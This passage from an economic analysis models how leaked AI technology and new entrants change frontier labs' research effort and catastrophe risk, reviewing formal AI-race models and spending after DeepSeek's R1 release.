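The recipient also needs people who can improve on leaked technology, and the leading companies can usually outbid it for them. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, the American companies still pay about twice as much. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

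Frontier companies may soon gain a further advantage from running many copies of their best models to do research. Epoch AI says this effect is perhaps noticeable so far and expects it to become much larger within a few years. Someone who stole the same model could do this too, but with a tenth of the compute, they could run only about a tenth as many copies.

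## Mid-tier and frontier entrants in the AI race

Recipients of leaked AI technology usually trail the frontier by some months and have much less compute than the leaders. To see how such a developer affects total effort, suppose three frontier developers each have a strength of 20 and a follower has a strength of 14. These numbers are illustrative, because AI developers do not publish what they think the prize is worth or what a unit of progress costs them. The percentages below depend only on the ratios between strengths, so they would be the same with strengths of 100 and 70.

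The three frontier developers alone would supply 2/(3/20) ≈ 13.33. The follower's strength is above that, so it takes part, and total effort is

Y₀ = 3 / (3/20 + 1/14) = 3 / 0.2214 ≈ 13.55

Each frontier developer has a 32.3 percent chance of winning and supplies 4.37. The follower has a 3.2 percent chance and supplies 0.44.

### Adding a fifth developer

Now a leak brings in another developer, whose strength depends on how much the leaked technology lowers its costs.

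- Strength 10: this is below 13.55, so the recipient stays out and total effort does not change.
- Strength 14: the recipient takes part, and total effort is 4/(3/20 + 2/14) = 4/0.2929 ≈ 13.66.
- Strength 20: the four frontier developers alone supply 3/(4/20) = 15. This is above 14, so the follower drops out.

| Recipient's strength | Total effort | Change | Each frontier developer's effort | Follower's effort | Recipient's effort | Each frontier developer's expected payoff |
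|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.55 | 0 | 4.37 | 0.44 | 0 | 2.08 |
| 14 | 13.66 | +0.8% | 4.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.01 |
| 16 | 14.12 | +4.2% | 4.15 | 0 | 1.66 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 15.00 | +10.7% | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 | 1.25 |

A fourth frontier developer raises total effort about 13 times as much as a second mid-tier developer does. It also cuts each incumbent frontier developer's effort by 14 percent, because none of them accounts for more than half of total effort. Even ten recipients of strength 14 would raise the total only to 13.89, and it would stay below 14 however many were added.

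If everyone values the prize equally, a recipient of strength 10 has twice the unit cost of effort of a frontier developer. A leak must cut the recipient's unit cost by more than 26 percent to change anyone's effort, by 29 percent to make the recipient as strong as the existing follower, and by half to make it as strong as a frontier developer. The existing follower needs only a 30 percent cut to reach the frontier strength of 20, which raises total effort to 15 without any new company entering.

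A head start would instead reduce new research, as it did in the earlier, smaller field. If the recipient of strength 10 started with one unit of finished effort, it would win 7.2 percent of the time without adding any effort, and the other developers would cut their effort from 13.55 to 12.87.

### Whether imitation shrinks the prize

These figures assume that the prize keeps its value. Recipients of leaked technology can sell similar models cheaply or give them away, which may leave less profit for the winner. The table shows total effort if the prize loses the same percentage of its value for everyone.

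| Recipient's strength | Prize keeps its value | Prize falls 2% | Prize falls 5% | Prize falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.55 | 13.28 | 12.87 | 12.19 |
| 14 | 13.66 | 13.39 | 12.98 | 12.29 |
| 20 | 15.00 | 14.70 | 14.25 | 13.50 |

A fall of 0.8 percent cancels the gain from a mid-tier entrant, while a fall of 9.7 percent is needed to cancel the gain from a frontier entrant. A recipient too weak to join the race can still lower total effort if its copies take customers from the leaders.

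But imitation can also make developers compete harder. Losing developers usually still earn something, so developers compete for the difference between the winner's profit and a loser's. Suppose the winner earns 30 and each loser earns 10, a difference of 20. If cheap copies reduce these profits to 24 and 8, the difference falls to 16 and total effort falls by 20 percent. If the copies mostly replace older models, they may hurt the losers more. Profits of 27 and 5 leave a difference of 22, which raises total effort by 10 percent. Economists call this the escape-competition effect, because firms innovate to escape rivals with similar products.

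How quickly imitators catch up probably determines which effect is larger. If they need six months, developers compete for six months of high profits from having the best model, whereas instant imitation would make the lead worthless. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately and all labs work from one shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research adds to a risk of catastrophe that they all face. In Gan's illustrative calculation, three racing labs devote 50 percent of their compute to capability research, but would devote 0.06 percent under full and immediate publication.

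Leaks fall well short of this because they are partial and late, and usually go from the leaders to the followers. Gan notes that even a voluntary release, if delayed, gives the publishing lab a head start and restores part of the contest.

### Why mid-tier developers spend heavily

In the lottery contest, a developer of strength 10 would spend nothing against these competitors. Real developers well behind the frontier spend large sums on research, which seems to contradict the model. Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for the leaders.

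The weaker developers may compete for a separate prize. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and some customers everywhere want a model they can run on their own computers. If two developers of strength 10 compete for such a market, they supply 5 units of effort between them. Mid-tier developers can then spend heavily without changing how much effort the frontier developers supply.

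State support can bring a weak developer into the main contest. If a government pays 30 percent of the costs of a developer of strength 10, its strength rises to 14.3, enough for it to take part. Total effort rises by only 1.3 percent, to 13.73. If the government paid half of the costs, the developer's strength would be 20 and total effort would be 15. A subsidy therefore has little effect on total effort until it makes the developer nearly as strong as the leaders.

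The contest may also have several prizes, as the programming contests did. A developer with no hope of having the best model may still make money from the fourth best. It competes mainly with developers near its own level, so the leaders have little reason to respond to its spending.

### A laggard that may become a peer

The lottery contest happens once, but AI developers compete over many generations of models. A recipient that cannot affect the current race may become a frontier developer later, for example by using revenue from a copied model to buy more chips.

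A small chance that a leak's recipient reaches the frontier can matter more than the leak's immediate effect. A fourth frontier developer adds 1.45 to total effort, while a second mid-tier developer adds 0.11. A leak that gives its recipient a 7.6 percent chance of reaching the frontier therefore raises total effort by as much on average as one that is certain to create a mid-tier developer. A 20 percent chance raises it by 0.29 on average.

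The recipient would have to close its gap in compute to take this step, so whether a leak matters for later races depends largely on whether the recipient can buy or make chips.

A company may also stay behind on purpose. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI that may be unsafe, and find that a firm may delay entry to learn from its rivals' experiments without bearing the risk. Such a firm spends little now but could move quickly once the leaders have shown what works.

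### When governments react to the leak

A leak can change the race even if its recipient never competes, because governments may respond to the news. Suppose a leak to a developer of strength 10 alarms the US government, which then pays 10 percent of each frontier developer's costs. Their strengths rise from 20 to 22.2, and the follower drops out. The three frontier developers then supply a total effort of 2/(3/22.2) ≈ 14.81. This is a 9.3 percent increase, almost as much as if the leak had created a fourth frontier developer.

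If the government instead imposed security rules that raised each frontier developer's unit cost by 5 percent, total effort would fall by 3.3 percent, to 13.10. Export controls that raise only the recipient's costs would not change the total, since the recipient is already out of the race.

Some US officials already see AI as a race between nations. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They argue that fear of losing ground can make governments act rashly, even if the rival's gain is smaller than it appears. They also mention the view that espionage would make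 any country's lead short-lived. A government that accepted this view would have less reason to pay for a lead and more reason to protect it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the reasoning of those who want their country to race as a game between two countries. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, although both do better if neither races than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs for leaving out much of the danger of racing. They also argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

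On this argument, a leak's biggest effect may be on what a government believes about its rival's intentions. The theft of a model could persuade officials that the rival is racing, even if the thief can do little with the model.

### Formal models of the AI race

The contest model measures developers' total effort. Most AI-specific models instead measure the chance of a disaster, which total effort does not capture. They can still be used to check how the number and closeness of competitors change behaviour.

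Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

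Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ. To win, the runner-up must choose a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning is therefore worth slightly less than s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up does better not to compete if

es ≤ Δ

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e and still win. With e = 1 and capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.3 has no effect because, as in the all-pay auction, only the two strongest matter. A third team with a capability of 0.8 makes the leader cut its safety level to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90 percent. A newcomer with a capability of 1.5 would take the lead and could choose a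 safety level of 0.6, which lowers the chance to 40 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams, drawing each one's capability at random between 0 and μ. The average gap between the top two shrinks as teams are added. If μ and e are both 1 and capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

More teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and if skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a 2.1 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Only low-capability teams take risks in this case, and such a team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

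The teams in this model do not choose how much to spend or whether to enter, so the model cannot predict total effort. It does support the idea that a leak matters most if it brings the recipient close to the leader.

In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab races harder when more labs compete. The labs are identical, and each divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win the prize, but faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's profits. Gan chooses the importance of finishing early so that, with three labs, each spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, then changes the number of labs.

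| Racing labs | Share of compute for capability research | Time to reach AI that surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In Gan's model, a fourth lab makes each lab speed up. This seems to conflict with the lottery contest, where a fourth frontier developer makes the other three ease off. The difference comes mainly from how Gan divides the risk. According to the model's formula, a fourth lab slightly lowers each lab's gain from finishing a month earlier, from 2.75 to 2.66 percent of its expected payoff. But Gan assumes that the industry's total risk at any given speed stays the same when a lab joins, so each lab's research adds a quarter of that risk instead of a third. Each lab therefore worries less about the risk it adds and speeds up.

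Gan also tries the alternative assumption that each lab adds the same risk however many labs there are. The contest's contribution to the incentive to hurry is then greatest with three labs, and labs can slow down as more join. Total risk still rises with each additional lab, up to the five that Gan considers.

In Gan's contest, a lab's odds depend on how many months it is ahead or behind, and every lab has some chance of winning. Gan does not study a lab that starts late, but the formula allows for one. If a fourth lab finished seven months after three level rivals, it would have a 16.5 percent chance of winning. Each rival's chance would fall from 33.3 to 27.8 percent, but its gain from finishing a month earlier would fall only from 2.75 to 2.71 percent. A late lab could take a large part of the leaders' expected profit without much effect on their speed.

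In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

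A leak to a new developer does not fully fit this model, because it brings new resources into the race instead of dividing existing ones, and the recipient may be much weaker than the incumbents. The paper considers one special kind of entrant, a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project can make private companies more cautious, so an entrant's goals matter as well as its strength.

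The closeness of rivals matters more directly in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster depends only on how far the leader has gone. The further its rival has gone, the more a firm gains from continuing, relative to its current profit. If the firms share a fixed-size market according to a rule like Gan's, the relative gain from a small step is proportional to the rival's share, so it is a fifth as large for a firm with 90 percent of the market as for a firm with half. A firm with a weak rival therefore has a reason to stop sooner.

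*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. The firms always race if the risk is low, but they can restrain each other if it is high enough. In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader pauses after going a certain distance beyond what is safe. Once they are level, they can advance together at the pace of safety research. A leak that helps the follower catch up could therefore end a race between two firms, whereas in the lottery contest a stronger rival always raises total effort.

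Choi and colleagues find the opposite danger, that firms may deploy too early when being first to market is valuable. This becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike, which leaks tend to cause.

| Model | Unequal rivals | Entry | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, with capabilities drawn at random | Compares different numbers of teams | No |
| Gan | No | Compares different numbers of labs | Only full publication by every lab |
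| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A public project with different goals | Yes, by a cautious public project | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Firms start level but can stop at different points | No | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Yes, one firm can be ahead | No | No |
| Choi and colleagues | Varies how alike the technologies are | Yes, firms choose when to enter | No |

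None of these models includes a leak that strengthens one weaker developer, so their results apply to leakage only by analogy. The results are more consistent on the effect of close rivals than on that of the number of rivals.

### Spending and releases after DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 with open weights on 20 January 2025 was something like a natural test. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out the month before, and OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The contest model predicts that each frontier developer would cut its effort by about 1 percent if R1 made DeepSeek a mid-tier entrant, and by 14 percent if it made DeepSeek a frontier developer.

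Investors seemed to expect a large cut in spending. On 27 January, shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17 percent, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion. The companies that buy the chips did not cut their spending. Their financial reports and statements to investors give these figures for capital spending, most of which goes on data centres and equipment.

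| Company | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025, as of early 2025 | Plan for 2025, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $52.5 billion | $75 billion | $91–93 billion |
| Amazon | $83 billion | about $100 billion | about $125 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $60–65 billion | $70–72 billion |

The companies raised their spending plans during 2025 even as more Chinese open-weight models appeared, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 in July. This rules out a large overall fall in planned spending, but not the cuts that the model predicts, which are relative to what the companies would otherwise have spent. Alphabet's first plan for 2025 was 43 percent above its 2024 spending. If a new frontier rival had caused a 14 percent cut, Alphabet would have planned a 67 percent increase without that rival. Nobody can observe what Alphabet would have planned, and a 1 percent cut would be impossible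 to detect.

The companies gave reasons that had little to do with new rivals. Alphabet cited demand for its cloud services when it raised its spending plan in July. Meta raised its range in April partly because it expected to pay more for hardware, which increases spending without adding effort. Some of the money also pays for advertising, online shopping and other services that do not depend on having the best AI model.

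Much of the spending was under way before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Microsoft had announced on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, on 21 January, so they must have negotiated it before R1 came out.

Changes in release plans are easier to link to DeepSeek. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive on 27 January and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. Four days later the company released o3-mini and let free users try a reasoning model for the first time. But OpenAI had said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so DeepSeek may have had more effect on who could use it than on when it came out. Altman also said OpenAI needed a different approach to open source, and the company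 released two open-weight models that August.

These responses fit the idea that an imitator lowers the value of older models more than that of newer ones. OpenAI gave away more of what DeepSeek could match and kept investing in what DeepSeek could not. In an essay that January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies put the savings from cheaper training into building better models because better models are so valuable. This is the escape-competition effect in practice, though both men had a commercial interest in telling investors that spending would continue.

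By 2026, open models were only months behind the best closed ones, but the leaders' public statements were mostly about each other. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him.

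In the contest model, each frontier developer would gain if the others agreed to slow down, and would lose little to a mid-tier developer that refused. But the companies gave safety as their reason, and their statements reveal little about how much they spent. That month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed, so each company has as much to gain from racing as before.

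Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics of government intervention, who warn that it could mainly protect the incumbents' profits. In the contest model, the incumbents have a motive to seek such protection, because a fourth frontier developer would cut each incumbent's expected payoff by 40 percent, compared with 3 percent for a second mid-tier developer.

None of these episodes isolates the effect of entry. DeepSeek was an existing developer that improved, and every frontier company learned about R1 on the same day, so there is no unaffected company to compare them with. Besides becoming a stronger rival, DeepSeek published its methods, which may have lowered other developers' costs. In the contest model, lower costs increase effort. R1's popularity may also have convinced companies that the AI market was larger than they had thought, which would raise the value of the prize.

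A better test would compare products within the same company. If entry matters mainly through imitation, a company should cut prices and research spending most for products that an open model can replace, such as general chatbots. Companies rarely publish their spending by product.
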